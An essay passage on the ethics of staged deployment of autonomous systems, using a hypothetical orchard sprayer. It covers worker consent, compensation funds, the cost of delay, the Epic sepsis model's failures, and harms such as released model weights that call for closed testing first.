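Consent is simplest when the test changes nothing for the people involved. Ethics boards let Gallifant and colleagues use patients' notes without asking each patient, because the risk was minimal and the research did not alter care. The staff in the experiment gave consent. Shadow mode still needs some oversight, because a sprayer running silently still films the people it passes. In American hospitals, silent studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says they must include checks for bias across groups of patients.

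Consent gets harder to obtain once the sprayer starts to act. A picker who depends on the grower for wages and housing can't easily refuse, so a signed consent form means little unless the grower offers the same pay for work in another orchard. Nobody can ask every walker for consent, so the manufacturer could choose orchards without footpaths for the first stages. It could put up clear signs in later stages, but these would only inform walkers, not get their consent.

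Compensation should not depend on proving what went wrong, because the manufacturer holds the records and an injured picker probably couldn't interpret them. A fund set up before the trial could pay for medical treatment and lost wages before the companies argue about blame. The fund doesn't justify a risk that a supervisor or a fence could have removed, because although money can replace a ruined crop, it can't restore someone's eyesight.

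Whoever expects to profit should bear the early risk where possible. The manufacturer's own engineers can work near the machine before any picker does, though they too might fear losing their jobs if they refused. It would be wrong to start trials where labour is cheapest and complaints are least likely. But leaving poorer farms out of every trial would also harm them, because they would eventually get a machine that nobody had tested on their land.

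#### The cost of waiting

Withholding a useful system can also hurt people. Suppose human drivers injure someone once in every 50,000 spraying tasks, and growers do a million tasks a year, resulting in 20 injuries. If the autonomous sprayer would halve that number, each year of delay would lead to ten injuries that it could have prevented.

The argument is sound only if the sprayer is safer, and a small release can't show that. An average human driver would have a 96% chance of completing 2,000 tasks without injuring anyone, and a machine ten times as dangerous would still have a 67% chance. So the case for expanding has to rest partly on near misses and on knowing why the machine stops. The harm from delay is still a good reason not to repeat a stage that no longer produces new information.

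Skipping the middle steps also puts the public at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers checked the model at one large hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all admissions. Patients had in effect been in a very large trial without a comparison group or a stopping rule. A staged release would have exposed fewer of them and probably revealed the problem sooner.

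### Harms that nobody should learn about this way

A staged release works by letting failures happen while they are few and small. That makes it unsuitable when one failure would be intolerable, when nobody could undo the harm, or when the harm would spread beyond the trial. Genetically modified bentgrass in Oregon caused this problem: growers could destroy the crop but could not recover the seed that had blown away.

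Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can no longer pause or withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. If the model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to settle that question in a closed setting before publication. A controller that could black out a whole region or open a dam also has to be tested in a closed setting first, because a staged release could reveal that such a failure is too likely only by letting it happen.

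The sprayer could kill someone, which is also irreversible. People already accept some risk of that from ordinary tractors, and a supervisor with a separate stop control can limit the risk to one person at a time. A faulty update sent to 10,000 sprayers overnight could endanger many people at once. The manufacturer should therefore send each update to a few machines first, and no single command should be able to make the whole fleet spray at once. If it can't build in those limits, it shouldn't connect the machines to a shared update server.
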